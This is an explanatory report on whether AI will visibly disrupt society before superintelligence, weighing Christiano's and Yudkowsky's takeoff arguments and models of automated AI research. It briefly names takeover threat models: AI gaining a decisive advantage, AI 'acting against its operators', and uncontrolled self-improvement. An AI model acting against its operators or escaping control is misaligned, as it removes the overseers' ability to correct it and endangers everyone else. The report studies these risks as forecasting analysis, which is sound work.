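# Will AI visibly disrupt society before superintelligence arrives?

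## What exactly is in dispute?

People who expect AI to overtake human abilities disagree about what the world will look like just before it does. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the disagreement in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. When he thought about plans for advanced AI, he pictured a world where "everything is already going crazy" because weaker systems had transformed it. Others in his field, he wrote, pictured a world that still looked much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the power to impose their will on everyone else. The question has since become more pressing. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported for the news site Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. If it does, any disruption that comes first must have begun already or be about to begin.

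### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans, and than human organisations, at nearly all such work. Many writers use "AGI" for something weaker. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version. The weaker definition also makes the gap between AGI and superintelligence look longer, because the gap then includes some of the progress needed to reach full AGI.

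The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, but other authors use it to mean the growth of AI's effects on the world. The researcher Tom Davidson separates the two meanings in his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* He uses "capabilities takeoff" for how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, and "impact takeoff" for how quickly its impact on the world increases during that period. Much of the dispute is about how far impact lags behind capability.

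Industry leaders use such words more loosely. Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", but he described existing systems only as smarter than people "in many ways" and said the world seemed much less weird than one would expect at such a moment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026. Introducing the text of that speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) called it evident that the early stages of "the singularity" are under way. A reader cannot learn from either statement how much the economy has changed.

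An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in a passage that Situational Awareness quotes (*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the process into several loops with different time lags. The lags matter here because a loop that needs only software could run inside a few data centres, while one that also needs new chips and factories would give outsiders something to see as it speeds up.

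### Why a "slow" takeoff can bring more change, sooner

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the present doubling time as about 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. So in the "slow" scenario, the economy grows more than six times as fast as today's before growth speeds up further.

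Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2035 in two worlds. In the first, AI starts to remake the economy in 2029, and output doubles between 2030 and 2034. In the second, growth stays near 3% until a few months before superintelligence arrives. The first world has the slow takeoff, and by 2033 AI has changed it far more than the second. Christiano meant this when he wrote that slow takeoff implies a larger impact on the world, sooner.

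Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over that sentence in a published chat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted a sudden takeoff, called the wording disingenuous. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so the large impacts they predict are also later, counted from the present. The impacts are "sooner" only relative to superintelligence. He has a point about the wording, because Christiano's sentence can be false unless the date of superintelligence is held fixed. But for anyone asking what the world will be like when superintelligence arrives, the arrival date is the right reference point.

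The vocabulary has caused confusion ever since. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024) that newcomers hear "slow" and conclude that advanced AI is a long way off. He thought a gradual takeoff might well finish sooner, because AI would be helping to develop AI from early on. He proposed the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. One commenter pointed out that takeoff could be early or late and, separately, fast or slow, with all four combinations possible. Another objected that "smooth" still suggests ordinary people will have time to adjust, when progress that looks smooth to a specialist may feel abrupt to everyone else.

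### Size, recognition and response

Three claims tend to travel together in this debate, and each can be true without the others:

- AI will cause large social or economic change before superintelligence exists.
- People will recognise that AI is the cause.
- Governments, companies or the public will then change how they govern AI, early enough to matter.

From here on, "visible disruption" requires the first two. Christiano predicted both, saying that "crazy stuff" would be under way before incredibly powerful AI arrived and that by then everyone would probably be "freaking out". The hope that governments will use the warning goes beyond these two.

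People may not recognize a change even when it is large. A firm that stops hiring because software does the work may blame interest rates, and its former applicants may blame immigration or trade. People may also miss the progress of AI itself. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so a bystander might see little difference between "extremely fast" and "world historically fast". Automated AI research could then speed up progress dramatically while pundits complained that the promised revolution had again failed to appear. That argument concerns acceleration inside the field, and it is weaker once AI affects people's jobs or bank accounts.

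In reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky said that the world did notice Covid but did not react as he and people like him would have: the American drug regulator kept its leisurely pace and nobody scrambled to build more vaccine factories. However, the research organisation Forethought notes in *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* that lockdowns in many Western countries went from unthinkable to normal within a few months of 2020. Together, these observations suggest that an alarmed government can act quickly and on a very large scale, yet still fail to take the measures that specialists consider most urgent.

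Governance can also change without much disruption. A single alarming incident, or a demonstration to the right officials, might be enough. One commenter on Raemon's post cared most about the time between senior government figures realizing what is coming and the arrival of the first AI systems capable of taking over, a measure that does not include unemployment.

### Where disruption could appear

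Forethought lists more than a dozen ways AI might first have a major effect, from faster growth and mass unemployment to cheap weapons and shifts of power between companies and states. To judge when such changes might come, it helps to group them by how many people must adopt AI before they happen.

| Kind of disruption | What people would see | Possible without wide adoption? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Layoffs or a hiring freeze across many occupations | Mostly no, though employers may stop hiring in anticipation |
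| Output | Growth in gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) far above its usual rate | Mostly no |
| Investment and prices | Heavy spending on data centres; dearer chips and electricity; swings in share prices | Yes, because investors act on what they expect |
| Security incidents | Damaging cyberattacks, or AI systems acting against their operators | Yes, because a few users or a single system can do the harm |
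| Politics | AI as an election issue, protests, emergency laws | Yes, because voters and officials react to news and forecasts |
| Physical technology | New materials, medicines and machines arriving much faster | In part: a few laboratories can make discoveries, but production and approval involve many others |

The entry for output depends on the unsettled question of whether AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up research and development. That view is popular among industry leaders, but Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* opposes it. If Epoch is right, large gains in output will come only after firms in many sectors hand work over to AI. On the industry leaders' view, a few research organisations could start those gains, although other firms would still have to build and sell what the researchers discovered.

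A technology can also affect people who never use it. Forethought gives the example of automated forecasting. If journalists consulted it and included the results in their articles, readers would benefit, just as people benefit from satellite data through weather forecasts. When many people do need to adopt a technology, it can spread faster inside products they already use, as spam filters did inside email services.

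### A rough formula

The dispute becomes easier to follow with three lengths of time:

- **L** is the time from AI that could have large effects if widely used to AI that fully automates AI research.
- **T** is the time from there to superintelligence.
- **D** is the diffusion lag, the time between a capability existing and its effects being large enough to notice.

Start the clock when the first AI that could have large effects appears. Superintelligence arrives after L + T years. The effects become noticeable after D years. The period of visible disruption before superintelligence is therefore about

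L + T − D

and if the result is zero or less, there is no such period. With invented numbers, L = 3, T = 1 and D = 2 give two years of visible disruption. Raise D to 6 and superintelligence arrives two years before the effects would have become noticeable.

This formula is the report's own simplification, and none of the writers discussed here uses it. Its main merit is that it doesn't depend on the calendar date. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 can agree with someone who expects it in 2050 about how long the disrupted period will last, even though people who expect the same date may disagree completely about its length.

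L has a precedent in the main measure of Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which is the time from AI that "could readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Like L, it measures what AI can do rather than what firms have adopted. Davidson's best guess is that crossing this gap takes 10,000 times more effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. But L has a different endpoint. It ends when AI can do all of AI research, which may happen well before AI can do every other kind of cognitive work.

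D differs for each kind of disruption. Suppose L is still 3 and T is still 1, and that criminals use a new capability within six months while employers take six years to reorganise around it. A cybersecurity agency would then see three and a half years of mounting trouble before superintelligence, while labour statisticians would see no disruption in that time. For investment, D can even be negative, since investors may fund data centres before the capability meant to justify the spending exists.

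The three quantities also affect one another. Davidson's slides describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, the resulting economic impact attracts investment, and the investment pays for better AI. Rapid adoption would then lengthen the disrupted period by shortening D, but also reduce it by attracting investment that shortens L. The formula also treats the start of disruption as a single moment, although most changes are gradual. D ends when the effects are large enough to notice, so if people take another year to recognize that AI is causing them, visible disruption starts a year later.

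### Three camps

Christiano and others who expect a disrupted world think that L + T is comfortably longer than D, so weaker AI will upend work, politics and the economy before superintelligence is built. Yudkowsky and others who expect an ordinary-looking world think that AI will improve faster inside laboratories than it spreads outside them, leaving little or no disrupted period. The third camp expects slow, broad change with no sudden jump to superintelligence. Its reason, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, is that how fast people and organisations change will limit the transformation of society more than how fast capabilities improve.

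Members of the third camp expect AI to have large effects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* calls the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity comes, for instance through AI that improves itself. In terms of the formula, they expect a large D and see no reason to assume that T is short.

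Cotra's thought experiment shows how far apart the camps are. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, robots, spacecraft and similar hardware. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year? On the fast view, they would progress hardly faster than before for some months, while AI software improves to vastly superhuman levels, and then make centuries' worth of progress within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI can only improve itself at full speed once machines have also taken over the physical side of AI production, so unusual progress in hardware would show up before 2028, and the world would become unrecognisable over the years that followed. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of catastrophic risk would answer that research might go modestly faster, or that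 AI might merely keep progress from slowing down.

Yudkowsky's and Narayanan's views are both consistent with economic statistics showing little effect from AI over the next few years, so that result would count against Christiano but wouldn't decide between the other two. Not everyone fits neatly into one camp. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, an undated wiki page, lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as agreeing with Christiano that significant change will come before AI reaches the critical level, and with Yudkowsky that a single project could still get massively ahead of all the others.

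## Would slightly weaker AI already have changed the world?

AI can disrupt society before superintelligence only if L, the time from AI that could have large effects to AI that fully automates AI research, is long enough for people to put the weaker AI to use. Christiano's 2018 essay is the best-known argument that it will be. According to Astral Codex Ten, he took over the gradualist side of the debate from the economist Robin Hanson, revisiting some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones. In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and objected to nearly all of it, often accepting the premise but denying that the conclusion followed.

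### From a worse version to a changed world

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI. He also claimed that an AI only slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both claims are right, incredibly capable AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed. As a rough illustration, Christiano imagined AI that raises growth to 50% a year coming before AI that raises it to 100%, and he guessed that they would be years apart.

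Hardly anyone disputes that worse versions of an AI come first. The disagreement is over whether a slightly worse AI would have nearly the same effect. Christiano argued that it would, partly because developers try to make AI useful. If some general ability would make a system far more useful, they will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it early. He therefore expected the first systems with that ability to be weak and later ones to become more useful in small steps.

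He also argued that investors have an incentive to fund weaker AI first. If a company can raise a sum X to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half of X to train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would earn huge profits for those six months. Anyone seeking military power has a similar reason to spend less money sooner.

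Christiano gave the same kind of answer to several other arguments for expecting a jump. Before there is AI that is great at improving itself, he argued, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. And by the time machines replace the last person in some process, that person will be adding only a little to the output, so output will not suddenly surge when they are removed. He thought the basic argument had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

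### The four-year test

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before a one-year doubling begins. He also predicts that this will happen. If the intervals could overlap, almost any takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, because that year would fall within a four-year period in which output also doubled.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked a general form of this rule against history. It looked for times when gross world product doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years or fewer, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably also broke the rule between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when it doubled in 6,000 years at around the time farming began. Records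 for that period are sparse, but at the growth rate just before it, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The three centuries after 1300 were nearly another exception, but output had already doubled once during the 1,200 years that ended in 1200.

The world economy can accelerate more abruptly than Christiano's rule allows, but the known examples are thousands of years old and rest on very rough estimates. The Industrial Revolution is not one of them, which modestly supports Christiano's view. None of these accelerations involved a technology that could do research by itself, so they are weak evidence about one that can.

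Smooth progress in AI doesn't guarantee that slightly weaker AI will already have changed the economy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part can grow steadily without having a major effect on the total until it is about to overtake the rest.

A small calculation with invented growth rates shows how. Hold human output at 1, and let AI output, which can replace human output one for one, grow by a constant factor g each year. If AI output is A today, total output is 1 + A today and 1 + gA in a year's time. The total doubles over that year when

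1 + gA = 2(1 + A), or A = 1/(g − 2)

If AI output triples each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do (A = 1). If AI output grows tenfold each year, the doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do (A = 1/8).

| Time | Total output, AI tripling yearly | Total output, AI growing tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before the first one-year doubling begins | 1.012 | 1.000 |
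| 3 years before | 1.037 | 1.000 |
| 2 years before | 1.111 | 1.001 |
| 1 year before | 1.333 | 1.013 |
| The one-year doubling begins | 2.000 | 1.125 |
| The one-year doubling ends | 4.000 | 2.250 |

If AI output triples each year and human output stays flat, total output almost doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling begins. If human output grows by 3% a year instead, the total rises about 2.2-fold over those four years, which passes the test. But annual growth in the table is roughly 2%, 7%, 20% and then 50%, so about nine-tenths of the increase comes in the last two years. Someone watching only the national accounts would therefore have about two years of unmistakable warning.

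When AI output grows tenfold each year, the economy fails the test badly. Total output rises by an eighth in four years, nearly all of it in the final year, and the economy still fails if human output grows by 3% a year. Yet AI makes no jump in this scenario, since each year's AI produces exactly ten times as much as the last year's. The economy passes or fails depending on whether AI output grows by slightly more than threefold per year, so the test measures how fast AI grows and gives little information about how smoothly it does so. Someone could accept everything Christiano wrote about continuity and still expect the economy to fail the test.

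The calculation treats AI and people as perfect substitutes. If weaker AI instead makes human workers more productive, total output starts to rise earlier. One contributor to the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* called this a crux but doubted that the effect would be large, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the share of time that part takes. If AI does half of a job instantly, the job gets done at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 99% it is a hundred, so the largest gains come when almost nothing is left for people to do. However, doubling the world's output would be an enormous change by ordinary standards, and under Amdahl's law an economy could do that with half its work automated. There would still be a period of disruption if people automated that half some years before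 the rest.

Yudkowsky told Christiano that if an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the first one-year doubling, he would happily argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the environment. He saw this as a case where a slightly worse version came first and changed almost nothing. Natural selection had favoured the human brain for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans. With the help of culture, and without any new brain parts, it was general enough to build nuclear plants.

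Christiano himself considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff. He answered that evolution never selected for technological ability. Selection acts mainly on individuals, and an individual ape gains very little from passing knowledge on to the next generation, even if groups that accumulate knowledge eventually dominate all others. Traits that aren't being selected for can change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected it to rise much more steadily than it did between apes and humans.

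Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because the fact that AI might develop differently from brains doesn't make smooth progress the default. Whatever evolution was selecting for, he argued, humans show that a small addition to a mind suited to a chimpanzee's life can produce one that copes with vastly more. AI developers might come across a similar addition at any time.

A week later, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about what the addition had been. Christiano thought it was mostly brain size and the number of neurons, which continued a trend that had already made apes exceptionally clever compared with other animals. Yudkowsky replied that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, and that if size were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because a bigger brain would have needed relatively little of their energy. Cotra, who joined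 the conversation, suggested that elephants have fewer connections between their neurons, and that intelligence may simply not have mattered much to the survival of most animals. Yudkowsky conceded that his view didn't require a major new algorithm to have appeared after the split from chimpanzees, since most of what made larger brains worthwhile could have been in place before then. This makes the comparison a weaker example of a sudden leap in design, though the leap in effects still needs explaining.

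Richard Ngo's *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)...?* is the most careful treatment of Christiano's reply. Ngo asked whether animals lack culture because evolution overlooked it or because a little culture is of little use. Experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest how a little culture could be of little use. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes along a chain whose expected length is 1/(1 − p). Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% gives 100. Knowledge would therefore suddenly start to accumulate in a species that slowly became better at copying. Ngo gave a 40% probability to explanations of this kind, 45% to an evolutionary oversight of the sort Christiano had in mind, and 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are complex and depend on abilities that had to come first.

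Ngo also put the chance that people will continually pursue all simple and powerful changes to AI at only about 30%. The field largely dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, and after a long oversight like that, a large improvement can arrive all at once. A commenter objected that the developers' cleverness hardly matters, because even clumsy developers keep the systems that turn out to be more useful, whereas evolution wasn't selecting for culture at all.

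The commenter has the stronger argument about direction, and Ngo has the stronger one about timing. Developers select AI for usefulness, so they are unlikely to overlook something as valuable as culture for millions of years, but overlooking it for five or ten years would be enough to produce a jump. Unlike chimpanzees, language models have learned from accumulated human knowledge from the start. If the ability to absorb other people's knowledge was the threshold that mattered, AI may have crossed it while it was still weak, much as Christiano predicted for general abilities. There could still be other thresholds, and we can't locate them by comparing AI with apes.

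### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's second example comes from physics. In a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor, neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. After 10,000 generations, k = 0.999 leaves one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while k = 1.001 leaves 22,000 for every one. A 0.2% increase in k therefore turns a dying reaction into an explosive one. Yudkowsky observed that someone did build an almost critical pile, with k just below 1, before the first critical one, but only about an hour before.

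He thought self-improving AI would behave the same way. If each improvement an AI made led to slightly less than one further improvement, people would have to keep the process going, but a slightly better AI would sustain it alone. A mediocre self-improver would come before the great one, as Christiano said, but possibly only a month or an hour before.

Christiano replied that AI will take over from human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are. If people double the performance of AI in a year, an AI working alone becomes the faster researcher once it can do the same in slightly less than a year. He saw no reason why AI would take over only once it could do so in ten seconds. In the later conversation, he gave an example of the sequence he expected, in which performance doubles several times at a year each, AI takes over, and the next two doublings take six months and three months.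 He expected an AI that could complete explosive self-improvement in two hours to come after one that needed two years.

Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but disagreed that the two-year system would clearly come more than two years before the two-hour one. He also doubted whether "as fast as the humans" meant anything definite, and asked when exactly human intelligence was as fast as evolution.

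Cotra then traced the disagreement to how long an AI, left alone, would need to set off explosive self-improvement. For a weak AI that time is infinite, because it would never succeed however long it ran. Yudkowsky expects that as AI improves, the time will drop straight from infinite to something short, while Christiano expects it to start out long and shrink over several years. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement. His natural guess was that the time would halve each year, and he pointed to the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard, which had been halving in a little over a year. But people can measure such a trend only for a task that AI can already do, and the two disagree about how long the time will be when it first becomes finite.

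The pile supports Yudkowsky's argument less than it first appears to. Growth is slow just above the threshold. At k = 1.001 the number of neutrons doubles about every 700 generations, compared with every seven at k = 1.1. Whether the crossing feels sudden therefore depends on how quickly k keeps rising and how long each generation lasts. Neutron generations are extremely short, but a generation of AI research currently includes experiments and training runs. If these continue to take weeks or months, AI could cross the threshold and remain near it for some time. The pile shows that a gradual change can have sharply different effects on either side of a threshold, but it can't show that AI will move through the region around the threshold in hours.

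Christiano's claim about overtaking has a gap too. It is almost true by definition if AI's research speed rises continuously from near zero, because AI then has to reach human speed before exceeding it. He also has to show that AI would spend years near that speed. He thought cooperation would help, because AI and people together would outperform either alone, and AI would speed up the field long before it could run it. He admitted he could be wrong in two ways. If people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research and then one day became willing, he would expect a sudden takeoff. And he found it coherent, though unlikely, that AI could fully substitute for researchers and speed up its own software without earlier systems having had any physical economic impact.

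### Most of the ideas, little of the effect

Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano intuitively assumed a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He gave counterexamples. No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that lacked just one of its ideas and handled a tenth of the transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes before their first successful aeroplane were not just slightly slower versions of it.

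Christiano thought that whatever the decisive system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing somewhat less well. He denied making any claim about shares of the technology. He considered the Wright Flyer a good example of his position, because people had to improve it a great deal before aeroplanes mattered. Inventions start small, he said, and by the time they have large effects they have become industries, with many competitors making many modest improvements.

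That reply deals well with the aeroplane but less well with Bitcoin. The Amazon example compares a single firm with its rivals, and customers may abandon a shop that is only slightly worse than another. But L depends on the combined effect of all the AI systems in use. Yudkowsky accepted that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement. A company might, for instance, sell superhuman translation for six months before the end, but he didn't think this would double world output.

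Yudkowsky and Christiano had more data on AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that defeated a leading Go professional, Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky considered it a clear break in the trend, achieved with little innovation beyond existing methods. Christiano tried to calculate the size of the break. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, equal to 16 years of progress at the old rate. Christiano reduced that figure to account for better hardware and flaws in the ratings. He settled on an estimate that DeepMind was ten years ahead of the trend, up from his initial estimate of about six.

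Ten years is a large jump, and he deserves credit for revising the figure in a direction that weakened his own argument. He explained the jump by the lack of earlier investment: few people had spent much money on Go, so a well-funded laboratory could make a lot of progress at once. If so, jumps should become rarer as spending on AI rises, and he expected it to rise enormously. He treated the atomic bomb as the largest plausible jump. Even that, he said, took the Manhattan Project years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

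Yudkowsky replied that a field can attract a lot of money without that money reaching the part that matters. The world was spending plenty on "better software" when a small team built AlphaGo, and plenty on military research when physicists built the first atomic bomb. A trillion dollars might go into AI while one group spends a billion on an unfashionable design that nobody else has spent a hundred million on. Christiano agreed that his forecast requires the decisive system to be a clear example of the technology that is already earning the money.

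This makes the disagreement easier to test than most of the others. A decisive system would support Christiano's view if it were a larger or better-trained version of a popular product, because customers would already have used weaker versions, and Yudkowsky's if it worked on different principles. Heavy investment makes the first outcome more likely, since competitors have reason to try variations on everything that works, but it can't rule out the second.

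### Would anyone have paid for half?

Christiano's investor argument depends on the claims before it. Suppose an AI system is worth little until its training cost reaches X, where its value jumps. An investor who spends half of X then earns very little. Yudkowsky made essentially this objection, saying that of course a more primitive version can make somebody rich if there are no sharp thresholds in the technology or in the world around it. The argument therefore can't prove that usefulness rises smoothly, but it does rule out the possibility that a valuable weaker AI was feasible all along and nobody bothered to build it.

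Yudkowsky doubted even that much. He pointed out to Christiano that markets are often late. In September 2021, share prices swung sharply over the Chinese company Evergrande's troubles, several weeks after Yudkowsky had first read about them. If traders react so late, investors in AI may not act early either. Christiano noted that the market as a whole had fallen only 1.5% over those few days. In any case, the example seems a poor match, because an investor doesn't need to foresee superintelligence to pay for a weaker AI that would sell.

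A better objection is that the owner of a slightly weaker AI might not release it. Yudkowsky argued that any AI able to transform the world quickly could also improve itself uncontrollably if its operators ran it harder, so sensible developers would hold it back. Less cautious developers might keep it for their own research. In both cases, investors would have paid for the weaker AI, as Christiano predicted, but the public would have seen very little of it.

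### How long is L?

None of these arguments gives a number of years by itself. Christiano based his estimate on current rates of progress. He expected that once AI's output in a field was comparable to people's, AI would take around a year, and certainly not weeks, to become twice as impactful. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson estimates that about three years will separate AI that can do 20% of jobs from AI that can do all of them. His model assumes continuous progress, so it can't settle whether Yudkowsky's thresholds exist. But even without them, L might be only about three years, which is shorter than a single four-year doubling.

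Yudkowsky's estimates overlap with these more than his tone suggests. Cotra recalled him saying that AI would go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours if this happened in the middle of runaway self-improvement, and in a couple of years if it resembled the scaling-up of AlphaGo. Christiano ruled out two hours and thought two years likely. Yudkowsky could also imagine a "very weird" period of three months or two years in which half-genius systems existed, though he added that nobody would allow them to build houses.

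At the end of their first conversation, Christiano said his main update was that Yudkowsky didn't expect new AI products to earn fortunes without warning. Christiano had assumed that someone who expects an AI to end the world without warning should expect this too. Yudkowsky disagreed largely because he thought regulation and slow institutions would keep even very capable AI from earning much. His forecast of an ordinary-looking world therefore relies on slow deployment (a long D) as well as a short gap between useful, weaker AI and superintelligence (a short L). Even if Christiano is right that this gap will last several years, people may have put little of the weaker AI to work by the time its successor arrives.

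## Could AI research inside the labs outrun the rest of the economy?

An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, while a bank or a hospital may need years to reorganise around the same model. If the company's research sped up enough in the meantime, superintelligence could arrive while most customers were still learning to use a much older product. How likely this is depends largely on T, the time between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence.

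### The software loop

AI improves partly because companies buy more chips and partly because researchers find better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same chips. A researcher looking for a better algorithm thinks of a change, writes the code, tests it on a small model and keeps it if it helps. Suppose AI can do all of this without people. A company could then run a loop:

1. It sets many copies of its best model to work as researchers.
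2. The copies find better algorithms.
3. The better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, or cleverer ones.
4. The larger workforce looks for further improvements.

The loop uses electricity and chips that the company already has. It can repeat without anyone buying a product, building a factory or obtaining a licence, so it could repeat many times before anything showed up in economic statistics.

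The loop need not speed up, however. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each larger workforce faces a harder problem than the last. Economists summarise the balance in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency here means the number of equally good AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. Write A for software efficiency and R for research effort per year. In a simple version of the standard model,

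growth rate of A = c × R × A^(−1/r)

where c is a constant and the last factor shrinks as ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, meaning each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

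With an invented starting point, in which the first doubling of efficiency takes three months, the equation gives these times for ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 13 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | About 10 months |

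T could therefore be short even if growth never accelerated, provided that automation gave research a large enough initial boost. T also depends on the number of doublings between automated research and superintelligence, which nobody knows. The model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes r, the initial boost, a limit to how efficient software can become, and a penalty for putting many researchers to work at once.

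### What could hold the loop back

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a company's AI workforce grows a hundredfold while the compute available for experiments stays fixed. The gain in research effort depends on how easily extra thought can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If thought and compute start out equally important, a hundred times as many researchers give about 30 times the research effort when σ is 2 and ten times when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, they give not quite twice the effort, and even an infinite workforce could only double it.

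Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, labour and compute could replace each other fairly easily. The second allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, and it found that the two inputs were complements, so a shortage of compute would hold research back. They had too little data to settle which version was right.

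Training time sets another limit. A better algorithm makes the workforce more capable only after the company has trained a model with it, and training a leading model takes a long time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added this delay to its forecasting model, and very fast takeoffs became less likely in the forecast.

In standard growth models, extra researchers bring diminishing returns, but a large enough workforce can still make progress at any speed. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, usually over several rounds.

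AI research has the same kind of limit. Parts of an experiment depend on the results of earlier parts, so adding chips lets labs run more experiments at once but doesn't make any single one finish sooner. Coordination is also difficult. A million AI researchers will produce far less than a million times what one does if they repeat one another's work, and Trammell observes that copies of the same model currently share the same biases.

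He calls the means of dividing up and recombining research "parallelization technology" and distinguishes three cases. If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds, and software progress explodes whenever r is above 1. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without setting off continual acceleration.

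Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is correct. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. He expects this to bring a large one-time gain. AI could also speed up research without a larger workforce by getting better at choosing experiments. He concludes that automation will probably still produce a technological explosion, but that we can't use past growth rates to predict when. The timing matters a great deal for T, because a takeoff that takes five years instead of one gives everyone else four more years to adopt AI and notice it. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and recording when additional agents stop helping.

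### Davidson's model

Davidson built a detailed economic model of takeoff in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The model predates most of the evidence on automated AI research, but later forecasters reused much of its structure.

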